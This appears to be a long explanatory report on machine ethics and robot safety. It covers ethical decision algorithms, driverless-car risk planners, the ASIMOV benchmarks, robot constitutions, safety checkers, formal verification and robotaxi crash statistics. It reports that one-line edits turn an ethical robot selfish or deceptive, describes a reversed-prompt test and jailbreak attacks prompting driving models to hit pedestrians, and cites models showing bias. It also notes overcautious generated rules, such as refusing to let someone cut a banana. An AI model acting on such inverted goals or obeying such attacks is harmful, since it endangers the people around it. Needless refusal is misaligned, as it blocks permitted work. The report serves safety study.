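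The learning method, inductive logic programming, searches for a logical rule that fits every correct verdict and no incorrect one. For each case, the program subtracts the scores of the worse option from those of the better one. It then looks for minimum differences that separate the right answers from the wrong ones. It learned to prefer one option to another if at least one of these conditions holds:

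- It is at least 3 points better on autonomy.
- It is at most 1 point worse on harm, 3 worse on benefit and 1 worse on autonomy.
- It is at least 1 point better on harm and at most 2 worse on autonomy.
- It is at least 3 points better on benefit and at most 2 worse on autonomy.

The health worker should try again if the patient's refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would cause some harm or deprive the patient of a major benefit.

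The next table applies this principle to the medicine robot, using invented scores. In the first two rows, the resident refuses because she wrongly believes she has a new prescription. In the last row, she understands the risk and has long said she wants no more heart treatment.

| Refused medicine | Accept: harm, benefit, autonomy | Try again: harm, benefit, autonomy | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
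| Vitamin, mistaken belief | 0, −1, +1 | 0, +1, −1 | Accept |
| Heart drug, mistaken belief | −2, −1, +1 | +2, +1, −1 | Try again |
| Heart drug, informed decision | −2, −1, +2 | +2, +1, −1 | Accept |

For the vitamin, accepting the refusal scores the same as trying again on harm, 2 points worse on benefit and 2 points better on autonomy, which meets the second condition. Missing a dose of the heart drug is more dangerous, so trying again is 4 points better on harm and only 2 points worse on autonomy. This meets the third condition and changes the verdict to trying again. If the refusal is informed, accepting it is 3 points better on autonomy instead of 2, which meets the first condition and changes the verdict back to accepting, however much harm may follow.

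No set of fixed, positive weights for the duties fits the ethicists' verdicts, so the simpler method of adding up weighted scores fails. Let *h*, *b* and *a* be the weights of harm, benefit and autonomy. In the antibiotic case, accepting is 4 points worse on harm and on benefit and 3 better on autonomy, so accepting wins only if 3*a* is greater than 4(*h* + *b*). In the cancer case, trying again is 2 points better on harm and on benefit and 2 worse on autonomy, so trying again wins only if *h* + *b* is greater than *a*. Together these require 3*a* to be greater than 4*a*, which is impossible. The ethicists treat a fully autonomous refusal as close to decisive, which a weighted sum cannot represent.

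It matters who supplies the scores. In MedEthEx, a health worker supplies them by answering questions. The medicine robot could base the harm score on whether the prescriber marked the medicine as urgent, but it cannot reliably tell an informed refusal from a mistaken one. "Try again" should therefore mean only that the robot alerts the nurse, who judges how autonomous the refusal is.

Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, extended the method to other fields, including assisted driving. To evaluate the results, they gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice dilemmas. Of the ethicists' 140 answers, 123 (88%) matched the system's. But 60% of the questions repeated cases that the system had learned from, and one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the system every time. Without her, 95 of 112 answers (85%) matched. The ethicists disagreed with the system most often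 about whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment. The Andersons hold that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists genuinely disagree, which is another reason to leave the follow-up to the nurse.

### Geisslinger's planner and the distribution of risk

An autonomous car passing a cyclist has to choose a path at once, without consulting a person, and nearly every path leaves someone with a small risk. Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp of the Technical University of Munich designed a planner for such choices in *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2023).

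The planner first generates many possible paths for the next few seconds and predicts where other road users will go. For each path and each person, it estimates the probability of a collision and the harm it would do, scored from 0 to 1 using factors such as speed and mass. It multiplies probability by harm to get that person's risk. The planner then compares the paths using five principles: keep the total risk low, give priority to whoever is worst off, treat people equally, take account of who is responsible for the danger, and keep everyone's risk below an acceptable maximum.

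The principles can conflict. In an invented example, a car has two possible paths past a pedestrian. Path A gives the pedestrian a 2% chance of suffering harm of 0.8 and the passenger no risk. Path B takes the car further from the pedestrian but closer to a parked lorry.

| Path | Pedestrian's risk | Passenger's risk | Total | Highest individual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.016 | 0 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
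| B | 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008 | 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.010 | 0.018 | 0.010 |

A planner that minimises total risk chooses path A. One that minimises the highest individual risk chooses path B. One that aims for equality also chooses B, because the two people's risks differ by 0.016 on path A and by only 0.002 on path B. A maximum acceptable risk of 0.012 would rule out A. A planner that considered only the worst possible harm, and not its probability, could not choose between the paths, because that harm is 0.8 on both.

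A designer can combine principles by giving each a weight. If the total risk has weight *w* and the highest individual risk has weight 1 − *w*, path A always scores 0.016, while path B scores 0.010 + 0.008*w*. The car takes the path with the lower score, which is path B unless *w* is greater than 0.75. A reviewer should ask who chose the weight and whether anyone calculated its effect in ordinary situations.

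The estimates matter as much as the principles. If the passenger's chance of harm on path B were 1.5% instead of 2%, the total for B would fall to 0.0155 and both rules would favour it. A prediction error of half a percentage point can therefore determine whether the two rules disagree, and pedestrians' behaviour is hard to predict. Geisslinger and his colleagues tested their planner on about 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, which can show how the principles redistribute estimated risk but not how accurate the estimates would be on a real street.

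### The Moral Machine survey and the German rules

Someone has to choose the principles, and one option is to ask the public. Edmond Awad and colleagues did so in *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018). Visitors to a website saw pictures of a driverless car whose brakes had failed and chose which of two groups it should kill. The groups differed in features such as number, age, sex, fitness, social status, and whether they were crossing legally. The site collected almost 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for sparing people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was weaker in a group of mainly Asian countries than elsewhere.

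The participants had chosen to visit the site, and young men were overrepresented. Each question also offered only two outcomes, so participants had to discriminate. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray (2020) added an option to treat both groups equally and found that people largely preferred it. The survey is therefore weak evidence that the public wants cars to consider a person's age or status.

In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the German transport ministry issued 20 rules for automated driving. The rules put the protection of human life above that of animals and property. If an accident is unavoidable, they prohibit any distinction between people by personal features such as age, sex or physical condition. They also prohibit offsetting victims against one another, although programming a car to reduce the number of injuries in general may be justifiable. The commission thought that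 genuine dilemmas depend too much on the actual situation to be standardised in advance. In 2021 Germany added the ban on weighing lives by personal characteristics to its road traffic law.

Another rule is that people who help create a traffic risk must not sacrifice those who don't. In the two-path example, this would favour path B, since the passenger chose to travel by car and the pedestrian did not. But the rule was written for unavoidable accidents, and it is unclear how far it applies to a 1% difference in risk.

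Many researchers think crash dilemmas distract from more important questions. Julian De Freitas and colleagues argued in *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* (2020) that the scenarios are too contrived to guide engineering or policy. A car with time to identify two groups of pedestrians and steer into one usually has time to brake, and its sensors cannot reliably tell a person's age, let alone their social status. In *Never Mind the Trolley* (2018), Johannes Himmelreich recommended studying mundane situations instead, such as approaching a crossing with a limited view.

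Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan, who worked on the Moral Machine, replied that the dilemma is real but statistical. They compared it to bull bars, the metal frames on the front of some cars. No driver with a bull bar decides to kill anyone, but across many cars the bars shift deaths from the people inside to pedestrians. Driving software can shift deaths between groups in the same way. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 cars makes 20,000 passes by cyclists a day, or 7.3 million a year. If leaving less room raises the chance of hitting the cyclist on each pass from 1 in 10 million to 2 in 10 million, nobody would notice the difference on a single trip, but the expected number of collisions would rise from 0.73 to 1.46 a year.

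The critics are right about the imagined crashes, but designers still cannot avoid distributing risk, as the defenders argue. A team should therefore spend little time on whom a car ought to hit and a good deal on how much room it leaves when passing, how fast it drives near schools and how hard it brakes with a lorry behind.

### How easily ethical code turns harmful

Any program that works out what would help a person also has the information needed to harm them. Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, demonstrated this with two humanoid robots. One played a human who has to guess which of two buttons brings a reward, and the other was an assistant that had been told the answer. About once a second, the assistant predicted the outcome of five possible actions: doing nothing, going to either button, or pointing to either button. It scored each outcome for the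 "human" and for itself, and both scores rose with distance from the wrong button.

The ethical version of the assistant chose the action with the highest value for the "human". When the "human" walked towards the wrong button, the assistant waved its arms and pointed to the right one. The researchers then changed one line of code so that only the assistant's own value counted. The assistant now went straight to the right button, sometimes blocking the "human's" way. When the researchers changed the same line to put a minus sign in front of the "human's" value, the assistant pointed to the wrong button whenever the "human" was heading for the right one.

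Vanderelst and Winfield describe three ways such a change could happen in a real machine. A dishonest manufacturer could program it to exploit customers, a user or technician could choose bad settings, or an attacker could break into a whole fleet. They suggest fixed settings, encryption, and a check with a secure server before the ethical code runs, but expect none of these to stop a determined attacker. They conclude that the risk raises "serious doubts" about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots such as driverless cars.

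The experiment shows that the change is trivial for someone who can edit the code, but not how easily an outsider could get that access, or that machines without ethical code are safer. An attacker who controls a car's steering can kill people even if the car has no ethics module. Vanderelst and Winfield accept that ordinary robots are also vulnerable, but think explicit ethical rules are an easier target because a few lines of code govern the robot's whole behaviour.

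The danger of tampering also depends on the design. Disabling a governor removes a safeguard but leaves the planner carrying out its ordinary task, whereas inverting a consequence engine makes the machine search for the most harmful action available. The design team can reduce this danger by letting the ethical code block actions but not start them, wherever the task allows.

The self-interested version of the assistant may be the more realistic warning, because nobody has to break into the system to create it. A home-care company that scores its robots only by completed deliveries has in effect made the same change. An inspector should therefore examine the values in the code as well as its security.

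### Should anyone build moral machines?

Aimee van Wynsberghe, who developed a method for designing care robots, and the philosopher Scott Robbins question whether moral machines should be built at all. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), they put the burden of proof on machine ethicists and examine the reasons usually given for building such machines: that they are inevitable, that they would prevent harm, win public trust, resist immoral use and reason better than people, and that building them would teach us about morality.

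Van Wynsberghe and Robbins's most effective objection is that a machine can prevent harm, which engineers already call safety, without any capacity for moral reasoning. A lawnmower that stops when a child comes near is well designed, but calling it moral suggests that it understands what it is doing and might even be responsible for it. They want companies to stop developing commercial moral machines until someone offers better reasons for building them.

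Adam Poulsen and seven co-authors, including Winfield and both Andersons, replied to van Wynsberghe and Robbins in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019). Each addressed the reasons for making such machines separately, and they did not all hold the same ones. They agreed that the scientific study of these machines has considerable value, but van Wynsberghe and Robbins had objected mainly to commercial products, not research. Winfield had himself expressed doubts about ethical code in safety-critical robots a year earlier.

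Paul Formosa and Malcolm Ryan argue more directly for moral machines in *Making moral machines* (2021). Broadly, they argue that some machines will face moral choices that designers cannot settle in advance, and that these machines should be able to respond to them. Work by Anderson and Anderson partly supports this. In *Robot Be Good*, they note that robots that assist the elderly may face ethical dilemmas even in situations that seem everyday. In their work on GenEth, they add that people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat one another. An explicit principle also makes it possible to explain a decision by citing the clause and the cases behind it.

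Van Wynsberghe and Robbins can answer that an unpredictable machine should not work in a setting too complicated for designers to foresee the moral choices that will arise there. Moor defends explicit ethical agents, but two of his concessions strengthen this answer. He regards computers' lack of common sense as probably the most serious objection to his project. He also writes that a robot might be competent to decide what someone should eat, but she might still justifiably want to decide for herself.

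Part of the dispute is about words, because the same few lines of code could be called a safety rule or an ethical principle. The practical difference is whether the machine balances values while it is working. If it does, it may reach a verdict that no person has reviewed. A medicine robot doesn't need to balance values this way when someone refuses a dose. The Andersons' dilemma has only 18 possible combinations of scores, so a group of nurses, ethicists and residents could go through all of them before the first delivery and store the agreed answers in a table. The robot would then be an implicit ethical agent, because people would have done the explicit reasoning beforehand. A car faces too many possible situations for such a table and must weigh risks as it drives, so reviewers have to approve the weights and examine the resulting choices.

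## Constraining robots that run on learned models

A table of agreed answers is useful only if the robot's software checks it before acting. A robot that runs on a learned model has no obvious place for that check, because no programmer wrote its behaviour. Instead, training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, called weights, until its outputs resemble those in a large set of examples. Suppose the medicine robot's supplier offers a new version that runs on a learned model and can follow spoken requests, pick up a dropped packet and cope with moved furniture. The home-care company would then need other ways to keep the robot within its limits.

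### From a sentence to a movement

Developers often divide control of a robot between two models. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's latest system, in which a reasoning model takes in camera images and speech and plans the steps, and an action model turns each step into motor commands. According to *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026), the reasoning model calls the action model as a tool and follows the video to check whether each step has worked.

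Both models process their input similarly. Software cuts the picture into patches and the sentence into word fragments, and represents each piece as a list of numbers. The network uses its weights to combine these lists in many layers. The reasoning model produces text, such as "pick up the packet". The action model typically produces a short series of target positions for the robot's joints, then starts again with a new picture.

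One afternoon the robot arrives with a heart tablet while the resident is asleep. Her daughter is visiting with a three-year-old girl and tells the robot, "Leave it on the table for her." She means the bedside table, but there is also a low table where the child is drawing. The robot has to work out which table she means and whether to leave the tablet unattended at all.

In conventional software, a programmer can write a rule forbidding a robot to hand a child a sharp object, and a tester can find that rule in the code. In a learned model, the words "knife", "child" and "give" influence the output through the same weights as everything else. The model may refuse to hand a child a knife in a thousand trials and comply in the next because the light is poor or the child asks for "the shiny thing". Engineers can make refusal more likely, but they cannot confirm by inspection that the model contains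 the rule.

### The ASIMOV benchmark

Researchers at Google DeepMind built a benchmark called ASIMOV to test how well models recognise everyday dangers, such as serving peanuts to someone with an allergy. Because they could not stage real accidents, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues generated most of the material (*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, 2025). They started with ordinary pictures from robots and people at work in homes and offices. A language model suggested a change that would make each scene riskier, such as adding a small child, and an image generator made the change. The language model then wrote good, neutral and bad instructions for the new scene.

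A second set of questions was based on injury reports from about 100 American hospitals. A model rewrote the reports as scenes with safer and more dangerous actions. A third set contained ethical dilemmas. People labelled about half of the 2,273 instructions in the validation set. Gemini 1.5 Pro classified instructions as undesirable or not, and its answers matched people's 83.6% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

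In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) presented the second version, which added video and questions about a robot's physical limits. They tested the leading models of September 2025, which newer ones have since replaced.

| Material | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 319 written scenes | Name the most likely injury | 92.3% correct on average for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 |
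| The same scenes | Judge how a proposed action changes the risk | 74% correct for the top models |
| 287 generated videos | Recognise the risk | Accuracy 27% lower than on text for Claude Opus 4.1, and 40% lower for GPT-5 |
| The same videos | Find the last moment when a robot could prevent the injury | Gemini 2.5 Pro was wrong by 0.75 seconds on average |
| 164 images | Point only to objects that the robot can handle within its stated limits | Models broke the limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

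The scores fall as the tasks get closer to what a robot has to do. One written question is about the most likely injury to a three-year-old who has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The question already mentions the pill, but a robot would have to notice it, which is the hardest part. A robot also has to respond in time. At half a metre a second, a robot that reacts 0.75 seconds too late travels another 37 centimetres.

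Even when a decision is correct and timely, the action model still has to carry it out and may make the robot drop the tablet. No robot moved in any of these tests. Robots also often need small, fast models that run on board, and these generally did worse. GPT-5 mini, for example, was 20% less accurate than GPT-5 at naming the likely injury. The scores are not accident rates, because the researchers deliberately selected rare and difficult scenes that a robot in an ordinary hallway would encounter far less often.

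Google DeepMind's ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark, from July 2026, comes closer to testing a robot's actions. Parada explains that it tests whether a reasoning model refuses unsafe calls to the action model, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. The company describes Gemini Robotics ER 2, a reasoning model, as its safest so far. Hansen and Xu report that the model stopped a humanoid robot when a person came near and had it resume work once the area was clear.

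These are a developer's claims about its own product, but the same announcement also reports a weaker result. The model correctly identified which of five stages of a task a video frame showed 57.4% of the time. That was better than its competitors and the 20% expected from guessing, but a medicine robot with this accuracy could easily mistake a half-finished delivery for a complete one. Outside Google, *CAPSafe* (2026) tests whether models can judge the safety of actions and plans in context, and *EmbodiSafety* (2026) covers both understanding a risk and responding to it.

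No single method makes a learned model reliable, so developers combine several. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares these methods to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. Combining them helps only if they fail in different situations.

### Training examples and feedback

Training is the innermost layer of protection. Developers add examples of safe behaviour, then reward good outputs and penalise bad ones. Jindal and colleagues tried this with only 200 images, each paired with a physical limit such as a maximum weight. The examples taught the model to list every object in the picture and mark whether each one respected the limit before pointing to an object. In a second stage, the model lost reward whenever it pointed to a forbidden object.

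The trained model broke the limits less often than any of the major models in the comparison. Its written reasoning was also half as long as before, which matters for a robot that has to act quickly. But the researchers produced the training and test images with the same method. The result shows that a model can learn this kind of exercise from few examples, but it is weaker evidence of how the model would behave in a cluttered bedroom.

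Training works best for dangers that resemble the examples. If developers included many scenes with toddlers and medicine, the robot will probably choose the bedside table, but it may still choose the low table if the child is hidden behind a chair.

Robots can also learn prejudice from their training data. An earlier study found that an existing robotics algorithm identified pictures of Black people as "human" less often than pictures of people of other races. That study used only a few tasks, unlike what robots normally do around people. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024) therefore tested language models on more realistic decisions, such as how close to approach someone, which facial expression to show, whom to rescue and whom to help at home. The models labelled "gypsy" and "mute" people untrustworthy, but not "European" or "able-bodied"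 people. They also accepted harmful instructions, including instructions to take away someone's mobility aid.

The study first appeared in June 2024, before GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and all the Gemini Robotics models, so it cannot show whether these models behave better. ASIMOV-2.0 doesn't show this either, because it measures injuries and physical limits. The home-care company would have to run its own test. It could write 50 requests for help, vary only the resident's religion, disability or ethnicity, and compare how close the robot comes, how it speaks and how soon it calls a nurse.

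### Written principles

A developer can also put plain-language rules in the model's prompt, the text it processes before every decision. Google's AutoRT, a system for gathering robot training data, used a human-written "robot constitution" that instructed the language model to avoid tasks involving humans, animals, sharp objects or electrical appliances, according to Slashdot's *Google's DeepMind Unveils Safer Robot Advances With 'Robot Constitution'*. Such rules suit a robot that tidies an empty office, but a care robot could hardly avoid tasks involving humans.

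Sermanet and colleagues generated longer constitutions from their pictures of dangerous scenes. For each scene, a language model wrote rules that would prevent the harm, such as never pointing a running chainsaw at a living being. Software then merged the rules, leaving out any that repeated or contradicted earlier ones. To amend a rule, a model invented a situation in which following it would be wrong, and rewrote it to allow for that case. Asimov's first law, for example, would stop a robot surgeon from operating, because surgery injures the patient. The amended law requires the robot to minimise harm.

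The researchers compared 339 constitutions by how often the model's verdicts agreed with people's. They tested each one twice, the second time with a prompt that told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, but still to follow its constitution strictly.

| Constitution | Normal prompt | Reversed prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
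| 32 generated rules, amended twice | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The best average, 84.3%, is 25.7 percentage points higher than the score without a constitution, but 23.65 of those points come from the reversed prompt. Under the normal prompt, the best constitution in the table adds only 4.1 points, and the three words "Do no harm" score 86.3%, nearly as high as all 128 rules. The model without a constitution was also at a disadvantage because it had to answer a vaguer question. The long constitution may still protect a model that someone has tampered with, but this test is mild because it reminds the model to obey its rules, which a real attacker is unlikely to do.

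The main advantage of written principles is that people can read and change them. The company could add a rule against leaving medicine within a child's reach, and a nurse could check the wording. But the model still has to interpret the rule. During a live demonstration, one model refused to let someone cut a banana because its constitution protected fragile items. Another generated rule required adult supervision before the robot touched a door handle, which would prevent the medicine robot from opening bedroom doors on its own. The best-scoring constitution is also about 298,000 characters long, which is too long for most people to review and slow for a robot to process.

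One generated constitution instructs the robot to ask for clarification when instructions are unclear, as it should with the daughter's request. The rule helps only if the model detects both tables. If it detects only the low one and identifies it as "the table", it won't classify the request as unclear, and the robot won't ask.

### A separate checker

A second program can check each proposed action before the motors carry it out. Sermanet and colleagues call this a "safety brain" and want it to be physically independent of the main model. They have not built the whole system, but they tested the check on seven driving situations from an earlier study in which attackers tricked language models into giving dangerous commands, such as to hit a pedestrian or drive off a bridge.

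A plain model caught five of the seven dangerous commands. It caught all seven when the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning and stressed that the scene was real. Models given some of the constitutions caught all seven without these additions. Seven cases is a very small sample, and a checker that misses a third of dangerous commands would still catch all seven about 6% of the time. The test also included no safe commands, so a checker that rejected everything would have scored 100%.

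The survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) lists many other checkers. SAFE looks for signs of failure in the model's internal calculations. Ask Before You Act measures how uncertain the model is about each piece of its output and calls a person when uncertainty is high. RoboSafe tests actions against safety rules that a computer can execute. According to the survey, researchers tested Ask Before You Act in simulation, and RoboSafe both in simulation and on a real robot.

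In March 2026, Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, presented a much smaller checker for robot arms. "Neuro-symbolic" means that it combines a neural network with explicit rules. The network is DistilBERT, a compact language model that they trained on short descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. It reads a description of the robot's task and estimates the probability *p* that the task is unsafe. The governor then calculates a risk score:

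*R* = 0.6*p* + 0.2(1 − *m*) + 0.2*V*

Here *m* is the larger of the two probabilities, that the task is safe and that it is unsafe, and *V* is their variance. For a task with a 70% chance of being unsafe, *R* is 0.42 + 0.06 + 0.008 = 0.488. If *R* reaches a preset threshold, the arm moves to a safe position. Otherwise it carries out the task.

The second term in the formula is supposed to raise the score when the network is unsure, but the variance is zero when the network is split 50–50 and close to its maximum of 0.25 when the network is almost certain. The two terms partly cancel out, so the score mostly follows *p*. The explicit rule is a single comparison with a threshold.

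The network classified 2,039 of 2,782 descriptions correctly, or 73%. It missed 419 of the 1,285 unsafe ones (33%) and flagged 324 of the 1,497 acceptable ones (22%). The governor therefore lets through too many dangers to be the conservative filter the researchers describe. At the same false-alarm rate, it would also stop about 173 of the medicine fleet's 800 daily deliveries even if all were harmless. The network also memorised its training examples. Its average loss, a measure of error, fell from about 0.62 to below 0.05 on those examples but rose from 0.55 to nearly 1.75 on new ones.

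The robot-arm tests used simulated tasks, and the governor received only written descriptions of them, so it would give "leave the tablet on the table" the same score whether or not a child was sitting there. Arkin's original governor, by contrast, worked from sensor data and the mission plan. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut plan to add cameras and proximity sensors, and to test real robots.

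A checker that uses camera images could catch the main model's mistake with the low table, provided it doesn't make the same one. Suppose the main model proposes something dangerous in 1% of deliveries, or eight a day, and the checker misses one danger in ten. If the two fail independently, 0.8 dangerous actions a day get through. If half of the eight come from pictures that both models misread, such as one where a child is hidden behind a chair, all four of those get through, along with 0.4 of the other four, for a total of 4.4 a day. A checker with its own sensor, such as a camera on the ceiling, may therefore be more useful than a more capable one that uses the same picture as the main model.

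### Limits on force, speed and space

The outermost layer is ordinary safety engineering. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* recommends connecting its action models to separate, robot-specific low-level controllers that prevent collisions and regulate force. Such a controller can cap the current to a motor, keep the robot inside a mapped area or brake when a laser scanner detects someone nearby. It applies these limits to every movement command from the model, so neither a misunderstanding nor a successful attack on the model's prompt can change them.

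Engineers can calculate these limits in advance. If the robot travels at 0.5 metres a second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and slows by 1 metre a second every second, it needs 0.05 + 0.125 = 0.175 metres to stop. Stopping takes 0.6 seconds, during which a person walking towards the robot at 1 metre a second covers 0.6 metres. The scanner therefore must trigger the brakes when the person is at least 0.775 metres away. At twice the speed, the robot alone would need 0.6 metres to stop.

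Learned models can also stop a robot when someone approaches, but they do not replace such a controller. Google DeepMind warns that the stopping behaviour of its earlier model, Gemini Robotics 1.5, is not a guaranteed safety-rated system.

Conventional limits have the opposite weakness to a language model's, since they apply reliably but take no account of what the robot is doing. A robot can stay within its force, speed and area limits while handing a child a knife or putting a heart tablet on the low table.

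Sometimes the team can replace a rule that depends on meaning with a physical constraint. A separate lock could keep the medicine drawer shut until the robot is at the bedside and the resident puts her thumb on a reader. The robot then cannot leave the tablet on either table, even if its model misinterprets what the daughter says and the checker misses the error. It would wait or call a nurse. However, a sleeping resident would get her medicine late, and one whose hands shake may need a different lock. Once the resident has taken the tablet out, she can still put it down next to the child.

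For now, the company could not use Google's latest reasoning model for this job. The model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026), forbids using Google's robotics models for safety-critical work, such as healthcare. The ban also covers other areas where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone, so it might apply even to fetching a blanket for a frail resident. The company would have to find a supplier willing to approve the use in writing, or keep the conventional planner.

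## Testing a machine and approving it for use

The home-care company needs evidence that the medicine robot is safe enough before it visits a resident alone, whichever software it runs. Engineers can prove properties of the program, simulate deliveries, stage them with volunteers, and count what goes wrong in real homes, but none of these methods is enough by itself.

### Proof, simulation and staged trials

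Formal verification is mathematical proof that a program has a stated property. In model checking, a common form, a computer checks every state that the program or a model of it can reach. This includes combinations of events that a thousand test deliveries could miss, such as the battery running low, the connection dropping and the resident refusing within the same minute.

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) applied the method to search-and-rescue robots, satellites and adaptive cruise control in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*. In such machines, one program controls the motors and another, called a rational agent, makes the larger decisions from explicit beliefs and goals. Proving that nothing bad ever happens would require a model of the whole world, so the researchers instead proved that the agent never deliberately chooses an option it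 believes to be unsafe. In their notation, the property changes from □¬bad ("at every future moment, nothing bad happens") to □B¬bad ("at every future moment, the agent believes that nothing bad happens").

For the medicine robot, engineers would first list what the agent can learn from the sensors, such as that the resident has refused, the dose is due or the battery is low. Ten such yes-or-no facts can combine in 1,024 ways, and the checker would try every combination at every step. It might prove that the agent never opens the drawer while it believes that the resident has refused. To conclude anything about the flat, the engineers must add an explicit assumption, for instance that the microphone picks up every refusal. If the microphone misses a quiet "not now", the drawer opens even though the proof still holds. Dennis and colleagues accept this limit, writing that their guarantees concern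 a system's decisions and not its external effects.

One advantage of their checker, AJPF, is that it examines the code the robot will actually run. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) points out that this happens beforehand, so it does not slow the robot down. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes a project that wrote Britain's Rules of the Air into an agent and verified that it always follows them. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) applied AJPF to a version of Winfield's consequence engine and proposed combining such proofs with experiments on physical robots. All this work depends on programs whose decisions people can inspect, so it would suit a short conventional program that controls the drawer but not a learned model.

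In simulation, the company could run a million deliveries overnight, move the furniture each time and replay every failure exactly. The results depend on how realistic the simulated flats and residents are. If no simulated resident mumbles, a million successful deliveries don't show how the robot handles mumbling. Volunteers in a mock flat can mumble, drop tablets and block the hallway with a walking frame, so a staged trial tests the real microphone and wheels. But it produces hundreds of deliveries instead of a million, and a volunteer who knows the purpose of the trial behaves differently from a resident the robot has just woken.

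Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined the two methods in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*. They tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system intended for level 4, in simulation and on the University of Michigan's test track. It had only 6 of the 14 driving competencies they tested for. It crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as the average human driver. Some of the dangerous situations they found were previously unknown. The crash rate depends on how closely the test traffic resembled real traffic, and it applies to one open-source system, not to commercial robotaxis. Still, outside testers found serious problems without exposing the public to them.

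The medicine robot could then move into real homes in steps, first with a carer in the room, then with a carer next door, and finally without a carer. The company should write down in advance which results would stop it from taking the next step, because it could otherwise choose a pass mark that the robot had already met.

### How many harmless deliveries are enough

Suppose the company wants to show that the robot does serious harm in fewer than one delivery in a million, and it has done none so far. If the true rate were one in a million, the chance of *n* deliveries without serious harm would be 0.999999 to the power *n*, which falls to 5% at about 3 million deliveries. After 3 million deliveries without serious harm, the company can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, because a more dangerous robot would have had less than a 5% chance of that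 record. At 800 deliveries a day, this takes 3,750 days, or just over ten years.

The general formula is

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*)

where *C* is the confidence level and *R* is the probability that a single delivery does no harm. For 95% confidence and rare harms, there is a shortcut: divide 3 by the number of clean deliveries. A three-month trial of five robots produces about 1,800 deliveries, so a clean record shows only that the rate is below 1 in 600. A clean year with the whole fleet, 292,000 deliveries, brings the limit down to about 1 in 97,000. If one serious harm occurs along the way, the company needs about 4.7 million deliveries to support the original claim, which takes 16 years.

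A short period without serious harm is weak evidence that a robot is safe. If the true rate of serious harm were 1 in 100,000, ten times the target, the fleet would still have a 79% chance of causing none in its first 30 days.

The calculation also assumes that the deliveries are alike and that somebody notices every harm. A double dose, for example, may put a resident in hospital two days later without anyone connecting it to the robot. Strictly, each software update that could affect safety restarts the count, and no company will leave its software unchanged for ten years.

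In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock applied the same formula to cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars travelling day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. This is the best case, because real cars will sometimes kill someone. To estimate a similar death rate to within 20%, researchers would have to observe about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars 400 years. Injuries are much more common, so a few million miles can be enough to support a claim about injury rates.

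Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot establish safety before cars go on sale. In *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, Kalra (2016) notes that 10,000 cars could cover the necessary distance in six weeks. Using that many cars would also expose far more people to a car nobody has yet shown to be safe.

### Robotaxis and human drivers

By June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had travelled 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to the company's regularly updated web page, *Safety Impact*. The total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but it does not show how the cars' death rate compares with that of human drivers. Waymo reports deaths and serious injuries as one category and compares its cars with human drivers only on surface streets, while the figure of 1.09 deaths covers all roads. The cars' software has also changed over those miles.

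The evidence about injuries and ordinary crashes is much better. Waymo did its own analysis, and *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is an independent one for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a third, based on insurance claims and summarised in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

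| Who made it | Waymo's driverless miles | Human baseline | Result for Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles on similar roads in the same counties, adjusted for unreported injuries and for where Waymo drives | 82% fewer crashes with any injury; 95% fewer with serious injury or death |
| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million, 2021–2024 | Police-reported crashes in the same urban areas, excluding freeways, with no adjustment for unreported ones | 68% fewer crashes; 81% fewer with injury |
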